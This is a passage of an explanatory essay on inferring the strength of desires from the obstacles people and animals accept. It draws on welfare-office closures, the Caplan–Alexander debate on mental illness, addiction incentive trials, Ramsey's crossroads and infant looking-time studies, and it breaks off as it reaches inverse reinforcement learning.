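The US Social Security Administration closed 118 local offices after 2000. Staff at these offices help people apply for disability benefits but don't decide who is medically eligible. In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li (2019) compared areas that had just lost their nearest office with similar areas that would lose theirs more than two years later.

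After a closure, applications fell by 10 per cent and the number of people who received benefits fell by 16 per cent, so the share of applicants who succeeded fell to about 93 per cent of its earlier level. The average postcode area had 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer approvals each quarter. If the closures didn't also harm the chances of people who still applied, nearly four in five of the missing applicants would have qualified. Closures most affected people with moderately severe conditions, little education and low earnings.

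The office closures added about ten minutes to the drive and about five minutes to the wait. Deshpande and Li attribute only 4 per cent of the fall in applications to driving distance, so measuring the obstacle in kilometres would miss nearly all of it. They attribute 54 per cent to crowding at the remaining offices, which also slowed applications and help by telephone, and 42 per cent to other burdens of switching offices.

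People at the margin of applying behaved as if an hour of their time were worth about $100, five times the $20 that Deshpande and Li assume when they add up the social costs. The $100 estimate assumes that crowding adds 15 hours to an application. If it added 45 hours, the implied value would still be about $33 an hour. For these applicants, an hour of trying to get an application through seems to have been much worse than an hour of ordinary work.

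In their appendix, Deshpande and Li show how a small change to Nichols and Zeckhauser's argument can reverse its conclusion. Two groups, one more able to work than the other, might each have attitudes to working that vary evenly over a range of 100 units. A new form that adds 2 units to the burden of applying for the more able group and 10 for the less able would then deter 2 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second. A queue might instead improve the selection of applicants by deterring more of the more able group, who lose more pay while waiting.

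They offer a second model to explain why the most severely disabled people were not the most likely to give up. Say benefits are worth 10 units to everyone, but people differ in what they could earn and in their chance of approval:

| | Could earn | Chance of approval | Expected gain from applying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very severe condition | 1 | 95% | 0.95 × (10 − 1) = 8.55 |
| Moderately severe condition | 5 | 50% | 0.5 × (10 − 5) = 2.5 |
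| Mild condition, few skills | 2 | 40% | 0.4 × (10 − 2) = 3.2 |

If the burden of applying rises from 2 to 3, only the person with the moderately severe condition gives up. This model shows that selection can go wrong even when everyone faces the same burden, k.

In Indonesia, a mild burden worked because richer households already expected to fail the test. But in the United States, most of the people who gave up would have passed, and many of them had little education to help them through the paperwork. We can expect an ordeal to select well only if people with more to gain don't also find it much harder, or if something else keeps away those with less to gain.

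### Small inconveniences

In Indonesia, almost two in five households at the 5th percentile didn't apply, although a $1.70 trip would have given them a fair chance of $130 a year. Surely most of them wanted the money. The 2013 version of *Self-Targeting* mentions shame, poor information and self-control problems as possible reasons, and notes behavioural economists' finding that people over-respond to small costs.

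Scott Alexander named this kind of obstacle in a 2009 post on the forum LessWrong, *Beware Trivial Inconveniences*. His main example was internet censorship in China, which stopped most people from reading banned pages even though free and fairly simple tools could get around it.

We can model the burden of a task as a fixed amount for getting started plus an amount for each minute it takes. Suppose a woman never sends off a ten-minute form for a €30 refund, but will drive for 20 minutes to save €10 on a pair of shoes. If we counted only the minutes, she would seem to want €10 more than €30. But perhaps a euro is worth 1 unit to her, each minute is a burden of 0.2 units, and starting any paperwork is a burden of 35. The form is then a burden of 37 units, which is more than the refund is worth to her, while the drive is a burden of only 4. Her choices are therefore consistent with wanting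 €30 more than €10.

Suppose filling in a form is a burden of 37 units to an employee. If she doesn't fill one in to join a pension scheme, we can infer that membership is worth less than 37 units to her. If her employer had enrolled her automatically and she hadn't filled in a similar form to leave, we could infer only that membership was worth more than −37 units to her. She might want the pension equally in both cases. Her inaction in the face of such a small obstacle is compatible with a wide range of desires, so a better test would remove the paperwork and ask her to give up something else, such as part of her pay.

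### Obstacles that change the goal

An obstacle may also change how much the agent wants the goal. We saw that a long walk spoils a concert for Carla because she arrives with tired legs. Other obstacles make a goal more attractive. A climber may want to reach a summit on foot but have no interest in taking a cable car there.

Let v be the gain from the goal when there is no obstacle, and let each unit of the obstacle change that gain by a. The agent goes ahead while v + a·c > k·c, so her threshold is

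c* = v/(k − a), as long as k is greater than a.

For Carla's concert, v was 12 and k was 2. If the walk had no effect on her enjoyment of the concert, she would walk up to 6 km. In fact, each kilometre takes 2 units off her enjoyment (a = −2), so she stops at 3 km. If each kilometre added 1 unit instead, perhaps because she likes to feel she has earned her evening, she would walk up to 12 km. If it added 2 or more, she would never stop. An observer could therefore find almost any threshold for a concert worth 12 units to her at the door.

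Some obstacles attract an agent by changing what she believes about the goal, which can look much like being attracted to the obstacle itself. For example, a long queue outside a restaurant may persuade her that the food is good. We could test this by letting her taste the food first. If the queue then no longer attracts her, it had attracted her as evidence about the food.

Welfare programmes use both effects. Subsidised food schemes often supply low-quality food to keep away people who can afford better. This reduces what the applicant gets, so her decision shows only how much she wants poor food. Nichols and Zeckhauser describe the opposite effect in a rule that patients must stay in hospital before an insurer pays for their care. They think most patients who are seriously ill would prefer to be in hospital anyway, so the rule doesn't burden them but deters people with milder complaints.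 But they mention a little girl with viral encephalitis who preferred to be at home, and President Reagan had the rule waived for her.

### Which obstacles should we include?

To compare how much two people want something, we have to choose obstacles to test them with. Any list fixed in advance will give misleading results for some people. If the obstacles are all walks, a marathon runner will seem to want everything strongly, and a man with arthritis will seem to want very little. Someone who can't walk at all couldn't overcome any of them, no matter how hard they tried.

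We could instead adjust the list to each person, but we would first have to measure another of their desires. Suppose a 6 km walk is as hard for Ana as a 2 km walk is for Ben, and we treat the two walks as the same obstacle. To know that they are equally hard, we need to know k for each of them, and k measures how much a person wants to avoid walking. We could ask how much each would pay to avoid a kilometre, but then we would need to know how much a euro matters to each of them, and so on.

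A bodily measure such as heart rate would end this regress, but two walkers with the same pulse may feel very differently about the walk. We also can't adjust the distances until Ana and Ben stop at the same place, since that would make them want the concert equally by definition.

Using the same list of obstacles for every agent ignores real differences between them, but adjusting the list for each agent requires already knowing something about what that agent wants. There are ways to reduce this problem.

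When we compare Ana's desire for the concert with her desire for the library, k cancels, because obstacles weigh on the same person in both cases. This is enough for a farmer choosing between giving mink a pool and giving them hay. k must stay the same between tests, so the agent should be equally rested and healthy for each. The method doesn't help an official choose between two applicants for one place on a course, because the applicants may have different k's.

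Using several kinds of obstacle can reveal differences in how they affect each agent. If Victor would pay more than Rosa but Rosa would queue longer, at least one of the obstacles must weigh differently on them. Even when every obstacle gives the same ranking, the ranking can be wrong. An illness can make walking, queueing and filling in forms all harder, so a sick person may stop first on every test even if she wants the thing most.

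A better approach is to choose an obstacle that we know weighs more on one person and see whether she would still overcome more of it. Suppose a euro matters at least as much to Rosa as to Victor. If she would pay €40 for something and he would pay at most €30, she must want it more, and we don't need to know how much more a euro matters to her. But if Victor would pay more than Rosa, we learn very little, because the money may matter less to him.

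We can divide each person's threshold by their threshold for a reference good, which is something they both want equally. Suppose Rosa and Victor want a hot meal equally, but Rosa would pay up to €15 for it and Victor up to €60. If each would pay twice as much for the course as for the meal, we would correctly conclude that they want the course equally. Animal researchers do something similar when they compare a hen's effort to reach a nest with her effort to reach food.

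The method is accurate only to the extent that the agents want the reference equally. If Victor has just eaten and the meal is worth 30 units to him, he will pay up to €30 for it, and his ratio will be 4 instead of 2. We would wrongly conclude that he wants the course twice as much as Rosa does. Food after a fixed number of hours without eating is a reasonable reference for hens of the same breed and size. It is much harder to find something that a rich man and a poor woman can be assumed to want equally, and cash is a particularly bad choice.

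It helps to look for evidence that doesn't depend on obstacles. The researchers could judge the ordeals in all three countries because they had such evidence: a survey of household consumption in Indonesia, water tests in Kenya and eligibility decisions in the United States. These measured poverty, use and disability, which aren't the same as wanting. J-PAL notes that some people dislike the taste of chlorine, so a family may need treated water badly and still not want it much.

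## Telling unwillingness from inability

When Ana turned back after 6 km, we assumed that she could have walked further but chose not to because the concert wasn't worth it to her. But perhaps her legs gave out. A *constraint* is a limit on what an agent can do, as opposed to what it prefers to do. If a constraint stopped Ana, 6 km is as far as she could walk, and she may have wanted the concert much more than the distance suggests.

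### A gun to the head

In *The Economics of Szasz*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2006) used consumer theory to distinguish unwillingness from inability. He was defending the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz, who held that diagnoses of mental illness are moral judgements expressed in medical language. In consumer theory, someone may not own a Ferrari because she can't afford one or because she would rather have other things. Caplan argues that physical illness, such as paralysis, mainly limits what a person can do, much as a lack of money limits what she can buy. He thinks most mental illnesses are instead unusual preferences. On his account, an alcoholic can stop drinking but values drink more than his job or his family.

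For unclear cases, Caplan asks whether changing the incentives alone could change the behaviour. If an alcoholic would stop drinking at gunpoint, he was able to stop all along and preferred not to. A gun won't make a paralysed man walk, so his condition is a constraint. If the threat fails, Caplan concludes only that the act was very probably impossible, because a few people might rather die than change.

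Few drinkers ever face a gun, so his evidence comes from milder incentives:

- Drug users buy less when prices rise. Caplan cites Jan van Ours's study of opium in the Dutch East Indies between 1923 and 1938. Van Ours estimated an elasticity of about −0.7 in the short run and −1 in the long run.
- Some psychiatric wards pay patients in tokens, which they can exchange for snacks, magazines or permission to walk in the grounds. Patients on these wards wash more, threaten people less and talk less about their delusions.
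- Patients hide their delusions to avoid treatment. The mathematician John Nash, who had schizophrenia, recalled behaving moderately to stay out of hospital. Caplan argues that if Nash had been unable to doubt that he was godlike, he wouldn't have thought that his freedom depended on a psychiatrist.

The opium figures describe a whole market, so they could reflect occasional users cutting back while heavy users carried on. People can also hide a delusion without giving it up. In *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness*, his 2015 reply, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander wrote that he would happily say Greenland was in the southern hemisphere to escape electric shocks, but would still believe it was in the north. Caplan accepts that genuine hallucinations are an exception and are like constraints, because nobody can stop seeing something on demand.

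One clear advantage of Caplan's test is that it doesn't rely on the word "can't". He points out on the economics site Econlib (2018) that people often say they can't come to a party when they would rather do something else.

### Coughs, itches and migraines

Alexander's main objection in 2015 was that physical illness often looks like a change of preference too. He described Alice, who has depression and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and Bob, a marathon-running executive with flu. Both call in sick, fail to concentrate and lie in bed. Caplan would say that Alice has unusual preferences and Bob faces a constraint, even though they are behaving the same way this week.

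Caplan answered in 2020 that flu affects both ability and desire. When he is ill, he can't lift as much weight as usual, and he doesn't feel like lifting any. Someone who is sick of his job loses only the desire to work.

Alexander (2020), in *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych*, replied that people mind having flu because they feel too ill to do anything, not because it limits how much they can lift, and that most of them would get out of bed at gunpoint. He once had a form of shingles that made him itch violently, and he thinks he could have sat on his hands if his life had depended on it. He could probably have held back a cough too, and a person with a migraine would go to a loud party at gunpoint. Caplan's test would therefore classify shingles as a preference for scratching and a migraine as a preference for lying in the dark.

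A defender of Caplan could say that the pain of a migraine is a constraint, because no threat will stop it, and that lying in the dark is a choice the sufferer makes because of the pain. That seems right, but then anxiety and craving should count as constraints too. An anxious person can't stop feeling anxious even at gunpoint, as Alexander notes, and a drinker can't make himself stop craving alcohol.

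Caplan had offered another way to draw the line in a 2019 post on Econlib. He accepted that incentives can affect physical illness, since a diabetic under pressure may lose weight and reverse the disease, but this takes time. A wife can sensibly threaten to divorce her husband unless he stops drinking right now, but it would be silly to demand that he stop being diabetic right now.

The speed of the response separates drinking from diabetes because drinking is an action and diabetes is a state of the body. But coughing and scratching are also actions, and they can stop at once while the infection behind them continues. Similarly, the husband can put down his glass immediately and still crave a drink for months. Both physical and mental illnesses combine actions that can change in a moment with states that change more slowly.

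Some symptoms of mental illness change slowly even when a lot is at stake. In a comment under Caplan's post, a reader who had worked in a psychiatric hospital recalled a doctor promising to discharge a depressed patient once the patient could talk with the doctor without crying. The patient badly wanted to leave, but took several days to manage a 15-minute conversation. This is only one person's recollection, but *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness* (Alexander, 2023) lists other symptoms that a threat wouldn't remove, such as the poor memory that can come with depression and the racing heart of a panic attack.

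### What a threat adds to a threshold

If a man stops drinking when somebody threatens to shoot him, we learn that he would not risk being shot for a drink. The same is true of almost anything that almost anybody wants, so we learn very little about how strong his desire is or how hard he would find it to stop under ordinary pressure.

Alexander gives the example of a woman who has looked forward to her child's wedding for years. Going is worth 100 to her, but she gets a migraine that makes staying in her room worth 200, so she misses the wedding. If somebody threatened to shoot her unless she went, her fear of death would add 9,999 to the value of going, and she would go.

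Suppose we saw both choices but didn't know the 200. Any number between 100 and 10,099 would explain them. If it were 101, a small bribe would have got her to the wedding. If it were 10,000, the pain would be about as bad as anything she could imagine. We could narrow the range by offering her a series of smaller incentives, but not by making a larger threat.

A constraint can also make something harder without making it impossible. Caplan himself draws the effect of flu on a walker as a budget line that moves inwards, because she covers less ground each hour. If flu cuts Ana's speed from 5 km an hour to 2.5, a concert 5 km away takes two hours to reach instead of one. She may stay at home for that reason, even though she could get there if somebody threatened her. The gun test classes her staying at home as a preference, but her tastes may be the same as last week, when she would have gone.

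### Is a craving a taste or a burden?

We could describe a craving as a stronger taste for drink or as a burden that makes sobriety harder. The two descriptions can predict the same response to incentives. Suppose that, without a craving, drinking is worth 30 to Tom and staying sober is worth 60. A craving could add 50 to the pleasure of drinking, or it could take 50 from the value of staying sober:

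| | Craving adds pleasure to drinking | Craving adds misery to sobriety |
|---|---|---|
| Value of drinking | 80 | 30 |
| Value of staying sober | 60 | 10 |
| Smallest payment that could keep him sober | Just over 20 | Just over 20 |
| Value of his best choice without the craving | 60 | 60 |
| Change if a pill removed the craving | −20 | +30 |

In both cases, Tom drinks but would stop for a payment worth slightly more than 20, so we couldn't use any bribe or threat to find out which description is right. We could find out by offering him the pill, which he would refuse in the first case and pay for in the second.

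Caplan bets that many alcoholics would press a button to get rid of their cravings. He doesn't think this makes them ill, since most people would like to be less lazy or more patient. He calls such wishes *meta-preferences*, or preferences about what to prefer. Alexander calls the desires people would rather not have *urges*, and those they endorse *goals*. Tom's wish for the pill is evidence that his drinking doesn't simply show what is good for him, and we can't get that evidence by threatening him.

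### Doing it once and doing it every day

Kevin Corcoran argued on Econlib in 2023 that Caplan's test depends on a hidden premise that people who can do something under threat of death can do it at any time, for their whole lives. He mentions mothers who have lifted cars off their trapped children but couldn't lift the same weight in a gym. Stories like that are hard to verify, but sleep shows the same problem, since most people could stay awake tonight if threatened with a gun but no one could stay awake for a month.

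Small daily risks also add up. Suppose a former drinker has a 99 per cent chance of staying sober each day, and the days are independent. On any given day, an observer would be right to say that he can resist, but his chance of staying sober for a year is only about 2.6 per cent (0.99^365). If an incentive raised his daily chance to 99.9 per cent, his chance of a sober year would rise to about 69 per cent. He may therefore need only a little help each day.

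Alexander imagines going for a run and stopping, as usual, after 5 km. A demon then threatens to kill him unless he continues, and by trying harder each time he manages 6 km, then 7, then 7.1, but collapses before 7.2. Alexander concludes that there is no sharp line between preferences and constraints. The example contains a real limit, at a little over 7 km, so Caplan can keep his distinction between the two. But the same exhaustion also makes Alexander stop at 5 km on an ordinary evening.

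Threats can also make a task harder. Most people fall asleep every night, but few could do it with a gun to their heads. If we took their failure as evidence of inability, we would wrongly conclude that they can't fall asleep.

Alexander adds that some people do choose the gunshot. Some depressed people kill themselves rather than keep trying to live a normal life, and police have shot psychotic people who ignored orders to stop. Caplan's exception lets him say that these people preferred to die. Alexander and Corcoran object that no result could then count against his theory. Their objection is fair about failed threats, but a defender of the test could still treat a failure as evidence of a constraint if the person understood the threat.

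### Irresistible desires

The philosopher Wright Neely proposed a similar test in 1974. On his account, a desire is irresistible if the agent would still have acted on it when presented with what he took to be a good and sufficient reason not to. Alfred Mele rejected this kind of analysis in his 1990 paper *Irresistible Desires*. A new reason can change an agent's motivation, so the fact that he would have resisted the desire if given that reason doesn't show that he could have resisted it without the reason. On Mele's approach, we need to ask what the agent was able to do in his actual state.

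Mele later gave the example of a man with agoraphobia who can't bring himself to go to his daughter's wedding next door, but would leave the house if it caught fire. By Caplan's test, the man prefers to stay at home. Mele thinks the man's fear may be irresistible on the day of the wedding, because nothing he can do or think about then would get him to leave the house.

It is hard to define "able" here without making every desire irresistible. Alexander suggests a rough model, based on research on lampreys, in which the brain compares the strengths of competing plans and carries out the strongest. If his urge to scratch is stronger than his wish to look dignified, he writes, he "never had a chance". But in that model, someone who slightly prefers tea never had a chance of choosing coffee either, so the model alone can't distinguish the agoraphobic from the tea drinker.

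The tea drinker and the agoraphobic respond differently to ordinary efforts and incentives. The tea drinker would switch for a few cents, or because a friend asked her to. The agoraphobic may have tried for years, with his daughter's wedding as a reason, and failed. If irresistibility depends on how much it would take to change someone's behaviour, it comes in degrees, and we should test it with the reasons and methods of self-control that the person is likely to have.

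### Cocaine or cash

Experiments on addiction use incentives of that size. The neuroscientist Carl Hart and his colleagues at Columbia University recruited people who regularly smoked crack cocaine and had them live on a hospital ward. Participants sampled a dose, and later that day they had several chances to choose between another dose of the same size and $5, paid in cash or as a shopping voucher when they left the ward. They usually chose the cocaine when the dose was large but often took the $5 when the dose was small. They gave up cocaine more often for cash than for vouchers.

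Hart's group ran similar experiments with methamphetamine. According to a 2013 profile of Hart by John Tierney in the New York Times, every user of either drug took the money when the researchers raised the offer to $20.

This is much better evidence than a thought experiment about a gun. It suggests that the threshold for a large dose was often between $5 and $20, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that addicts can't turn down a drug once they have had some. But the studies were small, with about a dozen participants or fewer. Researchers also avoid giving drugs to people who are trying to quit, so the results may not apply to the people who most want to stop.

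Turning down one dose on a ward is also easier than giving up a drug. Participants knew they could use cocaine again after they left, and could spend the $20 on it. They were away from the friends, dealers and worries that might normally lead them to smoke. The experiments show what one dose was worth to them in that setting, but not how much they would need to be paid to go without cocaine for a year at home.

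### Paying people to stay off drugs

Trials of *contingency management*, which rewards people for drug-free urine samples, come closer to answering that question. In a 1994 trial, Stephen Higgins and his colleagues gave counselling to 40 people dependent on cocaine. Half could also earn vouchers worth up to about $1,000 over 12 weeks. The voucher group's longest period without cocaine averaged 11.7 weeks during the 24 weeks of treatment, compared with 6.0 for the others.

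Nancy Petry and her colleagues published a larger trial in 2005, with 415 users of cocaine or methamphetamine at eight clinics. One group could draw for prizes when they gave clean samples, and they won about $200 worth on average. About 19 per cent of this group stayed off stimulants for the full 12 weeks, compared with 5 per cent of those who had only the usual treatment.

Most people in the prize group didn't achieve this, but that doesn't mean they were unable to. In 1999 Kenneth Silverman and his colleagues studied patients who had kept using cocaine during an earlier voucher programme. Over three separate nine-week periods, the researchers offered them vouchers worth nothing, up to $382 (about $6 a day) or up to $3,480 (about $55 a day). Of the 22 patients who went through all three periods, none stayed off cocaine for at least four weeks when the vouchers were worth nothing, one did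 when offered up to $382, and ten did when offered up to $3,480.

So for many patients who seemed unable to stop, the earlier incentive had been too small, as Caplan would expect. But $55 a day was a lot of money for most of them, and more than half still didn't stay sober for four weeks. Staying sober was evidently very hard for nearly all of them, even though some managed it.

The effects shrink when the payments end. Lois Benishek and her colleagues combined trials of prize-based programmes in 2014 and found a moderate benefit during treatment, a smaller one up to three months later and none at six months. But a broader analysis by Meredith Ginley and colleagues in 2021 found that, about six months after treatment, the odds of abstinence were 1.22 times as high among people who had received incentives as in the comparison group. If 20 per cent of the comparison group were abstinent, about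 23 per cent of the incentive group would be.

Smokers show a similar pattern. Kevin Volpp and his colleagues studied 878 employees of an American company who smoked, and offered some of them up to $750 to quit. About a year into the trial, 14.7 per cent of those offered money had stopped, compared with 5.0 per cent of the rest. Six months later, after the payments had ended, the figures were 9.4 and 3.6 per cent.

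Caplan and Alexander can both explain the relapses. Caplan can say people went back to drugs because the price of using them had gone back to normal. Alexander can say staying sober had been a struggle throughout, and the money had only made the struggle worthwhile. As with Tom, we would have to find out whether the people who relapsed wanted to lose the craving.

### When raising the stakes helps

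Raising the stakes is most useful when we can measure how well someone does and see whether they keep improving. Suppose Lena and Omar each define 10 words out of 20 on a vocabulary test. We offer them €1 for every extra word, and then €10. Lena gets to 16, while Omar stays at 10. If Omar has worked hard stacking chairs for €1 each, we know he wants the money and trusts us to pay. He probably doesn't know the other words, whereas Lena hadn't been trying her hardest.

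This works because the test is short, the result is easy to check, and a few euros are unlikely to make either of them too nervous to think, as a gun might. It would work less well for drinking, where success means keeping something up for years and the person may face a different temptation every day. We would then need to keep the incentive in place for as long as the behaviour we want to measure, and increase it gradually, as Silverman's group did.

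Even then, a flat response shows only that someone can't do something yet. No sum of money could get Omar to define the other ten words this afternoon, but for €10 each he might well learn them by next week.

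## What the agent believes about the obstacle and the reward

Someone who badly wants a thing may still refuse a small obstacle because she doubts that overcoming it will get her what she wants. If Ana thinks a concert has probably sold out, she won't walk far to find out. Our formula for her threshold, c* = Δu/k, left this out by assuming that she was certain to hear the concert if she walked there.

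Let p be the probability, in the agent's own opinion, that she will get the thing if she overcomes the obstacle. If failure leaves her no worse off than staying at home, apart from the wasted walk, her expected gain is p × Δu. She bears the burden of the walk whether she succeeds or not, so her threshold is

c* = pΔu/k.

Suppose two people are thinking of walking to a concert, and we can measure their utility in the same units. A kilometre is a burden of 2 to each of them:

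| | Ida | Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from hearing the concert | 60 | 15 |
| Chance of a ticket, in their own opinion | 20% | 80% |
| Expected gain from going | 12 | 12 |
| Longest walk each would accept | 6 km | 6 km |

Ida wants to hear the concert four times as much as Jonas does, but they stop at the same point.

Comparing two thresholds of the same person cancels k, but it cancels p only if she is equally confident about both goals. Suppose Ana would walk 6 km to the concert and 2 km to the library. If she is equally confident about both, her gain from the concert is three times her gain from the library. If she is sure that the library is open but thinks she has only an even chance of getting a ticket, it is six times.

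We can avoid the problem with an obstacle that the agent bears only if she succeeds, such as the price of a ticket, which a box office charges only to people who get one. If the hall is next door, Ida will go in and ask as long as p × (Δu − k × price) is above zero, which doesn't depend on p unless p is zero. If a euro is a burden of 1 to both, Ida will pay up to €60 and Jonas up to €15. By contrast, a walk, a queue or a hundred presses of a lever comes before the reward, so the agent loses the effort if the reward doesn't arrive.

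### Misjudging the obstacle

An agent chooses based on the distance she expects, which may differ from the distance an observer measures. If Ana is willing to walk up to 6 km but thinks every route is one and a half times as long as it is, she will refuse any walk of more than 4 km. In general, if she overestimates an obstacle by a factor of b, an observer will record a threshold of pΔu/(k × b). A low threshold could mean that she overestimates the distance, has doubts about the tickets, is tired, or is not very interested in the band.

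If she underestimates the obstacle and finds out on the way, an observer can make the opposite mistake. Suppose Ana believes that the hall is 5 km away when it is 9 km away, and that she can catch a free bus home from anywhere on the route. Her threshold is 6 km, so she sets out. After 5 km she sees a sign saying that the hall is another 4 km away. She can't get the first 5 km back, so she weighs the concert against only the remaining distance and keeps going. An observer who sees her walk all 9 km could conclude that her threshold is at least 9 km, when it is 6 km.

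Animal researchers can deal with an animal's errors about the obstacle and the reward by letting it practise first, as Warden did with his rats. But a person applying for a benefit for the first time has to guess how long the form will take and whether the application will succeed.

### Ramsey's crossroads

In *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926, the philosopher Frank Ramsey used an obstacle to measure belief instead of desire. A traveller at a crossroads thinks he knows which road to take but isn't sure. He sees someone he could ask, some way off across the fields. The more confident he is, the shorter the distance he would go to check, so Ramsey proposed using that distance to measure his confidence.

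Let r be the value to him of arriving at the right place and w the value of arriving at the wrong one. Let f(x) be the burden of going x yards to ask, and p his degree of belief that he has picked the right road. If he doesn't ask, he can expect

p × r + (1 − p) × w.

If he asks, and the person knows the way, he will certainly arrive, so he gets r − f(x). Asking is better when r − f(x) is the larger of the two, which simplifies to

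f(x) < (1 − p) × (r − w).

At the greatest distance he would go, d, the two sides are equal. Solving for p gives Ramsey's formula:

p = 1 − f(d)/(r − w).

Suppose arriving at the right place is worth 100 more to the traveller than arriving at the wrong one, and every hundred yards is a burden of 5. If he would go up to 400 yards to ask, f(d) is 20 and his confidence is 0.8. Another traveller who would go just as far, but has only 50 at stake, has a confidence of 0.6. Ramsey therefore needs to know how much the traveller wants to arrive before he can measure belief, just as we need to know p before we can measure desire.

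We can sometimes find both, because doubt makes the traveller less willing to set out and more willing to ask. Suppose that arriving at the wrong place is no better than staying at home, and that every kilometre is equally burdensome. With nobody to ask, the longest road he would take is D = p(r − w)/k. On a short road, the longest detour he would make to ask is d = (1 − p)(r − w)/k. The unknown stakes and the unknown k cancel if we divide one distance by the sum of the two:

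p = D/(D + d).

If he would walk 4 km along the road or 1 km across the fields, his confidence is 4/5, and he would walk 5 km to his destination if he were sure of the way. This assumes he trusts the stranger's directions completely.

Ramsey wanted a measure based on action because he thought feelings were a poor guide to belief. People believe the things they take for granted very firmly but feel hardly anything about them. Later in the essay he described a more general method that doesn't require knowing the agent's beliefs or desires in advance. We look for an event that Ana doesn't care about in itself, such as how a coin lands, and offer her two gambles. In one she gets the concert on heads and the library on tails, and in the other she gets the reverse. If she prefers the concert to the library but doesn't mind which gamble she gets, she must think heads and tails are equally likely.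 We can then use the coin to compare the gaps between her utilities, and use those utilities to measure her other beliefs.

The method works only if Ana chooses whatever has the highest expected utility. Ramsey admitted that psychologists had given up the theory that people choose this way, but he thought it was close to the truth in the cases that concerned him.

### What infants infer from a barrier

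People seem to make a simple version of this inference before they can walk. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, showed 80 infants animated films of a round character that could approach either of two others. For one, it jumped a low barrier but turned back from a medium one; for the other, it jumped the medium barrier but turned back from a high one. The infants therefore saw which barrier the character would jump and which it would refuse for each goal, which is what an observer needs to find a threshold.

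The infants then saw the character standing between the two goals on level ground, with no barriers. In some films it went to the goal it had done more to reach, and in others it went to the other one. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect, so the researchers timed how long they looked. Two further experiments replaced the barriers with ramps and with gaps in the floor:

| Obstacle | Infants | Looking time when it chose the goal it had done less for | Looking time when it chose the goal it had done more for | Effect, in standard deviations |
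|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | 24 | 28.4 s | 21.8 s | 0.50 |
| Ramps | 24 | 30.9 s | 27.1 s | 0.41 |
| Gaps | 32 | 23.1 s | 17.5 s | 0.40 |

The character approached each goal equally often, so the infants couldn't have relied on counting its visits. The ramps ruled out the length and speed of the movement as explanations, and the gaps ruled out its height. Liu and colleagues didn't predict which film the infants would look at longer in the first experiment, but they correctly predicted it in the other two. The experiments support one another because each used new infants and a new obstacle, although one research group ran all of them. Looking time is also an indirect measure. It can show that infants expect one choice more than the other, but not that they have any idea how much more the character wants it.

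Infants seem to learn about an agent's goal from its effort only if the situation required that effort. In *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, Hernik and Southgate (2012) showed 16 infants a block that went round a wall to reach an object. When a second object appeared, 12 of the 16 looked longer when the block went to the new object than when it went to the old one. Only seven of another 16 infants did so after seeing the block take the same path with no wall in the way. Without the wall, the detour was not evidence that the block wanted the object enough to accept a longer journey.

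### Working backwards from a choice

Liu and colleagues explain their results with a model that psychologists call the *naive utility calculus*. It describes an observer who assumes that agents choose the action with the highest utility, where utility is reward minus cost:

U = R − C.

The observer uses this assumption to predict actions from rewards and costs, and then works backwards from an action to the rewards and costs that probably led to it. The second step is called *inverse planning*, and it follows Bayes' theorem:

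P(R, C | A) is proportional to P(A | R, C) × P(R, C).

Here P(R, C) is the probability the observer gave to reward R and cost C before seeing action A, and P(A | R, C) is the probability that an agent with that reward and cost would take action A.

Suppose that in an invented version of the barrier film, jumping the low, medium and high barriers takes 1, 3 and 5 units of effort. The observer thinks at first that each goal is equally likely to be worth 2 or 4 units to the character. The character sometimes chooses the worse option. It jumps 73 per cent of the time when jumping is better than turning back by 1 unit, and 95 per cent of the time when jumping is better by 3 units. When jumping is worse by 1 or 3 units, it turns back 73 or 95 per cent of the time, respectively.

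For one goal, the character jumped the low barrier but turned back from the medium barrier. If the goal is worth 4, the probability of doing both is 0.95 × 0.27, or about 0.26. If it is worth 2, the probability is 0.73 × 0.73, or about 0.53. The observer should therefore think there is about a one in three chance that this goal is worth 4. The same arithmetic gives about a two in three chance for the second goal, because the character jumped the medium barrier to reach it. So the observer should expect the character to choose the second goal when both are equally easy to reach.

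The model also allows the cost to depend on who is acting, as our k does. Some evidence suggests that toddlers take this into account. *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* (Woo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 16-month-olds watched characters push boulders uphill. Fifteen of 20 toddlers reached for a helper who had assisted the character on a steep hill rather than one who had assisted the character on a shallow hill. In another experiment, the two tasks were the same but one character was weaker, and toddlers preferred to look at the helper who had assisted the weaker character.

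### Danger that never leads to harm

A jump over a deep trench takes no more effort than a jump over a shallow one of the same width, but a fall into the deep one would be more dangerous. *Dangerous Ground* (Liu, Pepe and colleagues, 2022) repeated the design of the 2017 experiments with trenches of different depths and 32 infants aged about 13 months. The character's jumps were identical and always succeeded. Infants looked for 24.6 seconds on average when the character later chose the goal it had risked less for, and 21.5 seconds when it chose the one it had risked more for. The effect was 0.34 standard deviations.

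Thirty-two 10-month-olds saw the same films, and their looking times hardly differed (19.5 and 19.2 seconds). The difference between the two age groups was not statistically significant, so these results don't show that the ability appears between 10 and 13 months.

The researchers also tested whether infants expect a character to avoid danger when two goals seem equally valuable. Thirty 13-month-olds looked longer when the character jumped a deep trench instead of a shallow one. A preregistered replication over video calls, with 42 infants aged 12 to 15 months, found the same effect (22.4 seconds for the deep trench and 17.6 for the shallow one). Ten-month-olds showed the effect in the laboratory but not over video calls. When the researchers pooled these experiments, the older infants differed from the younger ones.

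One way to explain the result is that infants simply treat deep trenches as costly, as they do high barriers. Another is that they think about what could go wrong. If p is the chance of a successful jump and L is the harm from a fall, the utility of jumping is

p × R − (1 − p) × L − C.

Suppose the character has a 1 per cent chance of falling into either trench, and a fall would mean a loss of 100 in the shallow one and 1,000 in the deep one. The danger then adds an expected loss of 1 for the shallow trench and 10 for the deep one, even if the character never falls. Liu and colleagues say their results fit both explanations.

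The inference from danger also depends on what the character knows. Someone who jumps a deep trench in the dark, thinking it is shallow, hasn't shown that she badly wants to reach the other side. In the films, the character went up to the edge before it jumped or turned back, so infants had reason to think it knew the depth.

### The same behaviour from different minds

All of these observers assume that agents try to get what they want without wasting effort. Computer scientists make similar assumptions in *inverse reinforcement learning*, where they try to infer a reward from an agent's actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, they start with the reward and train a program to choose actions that earn it.

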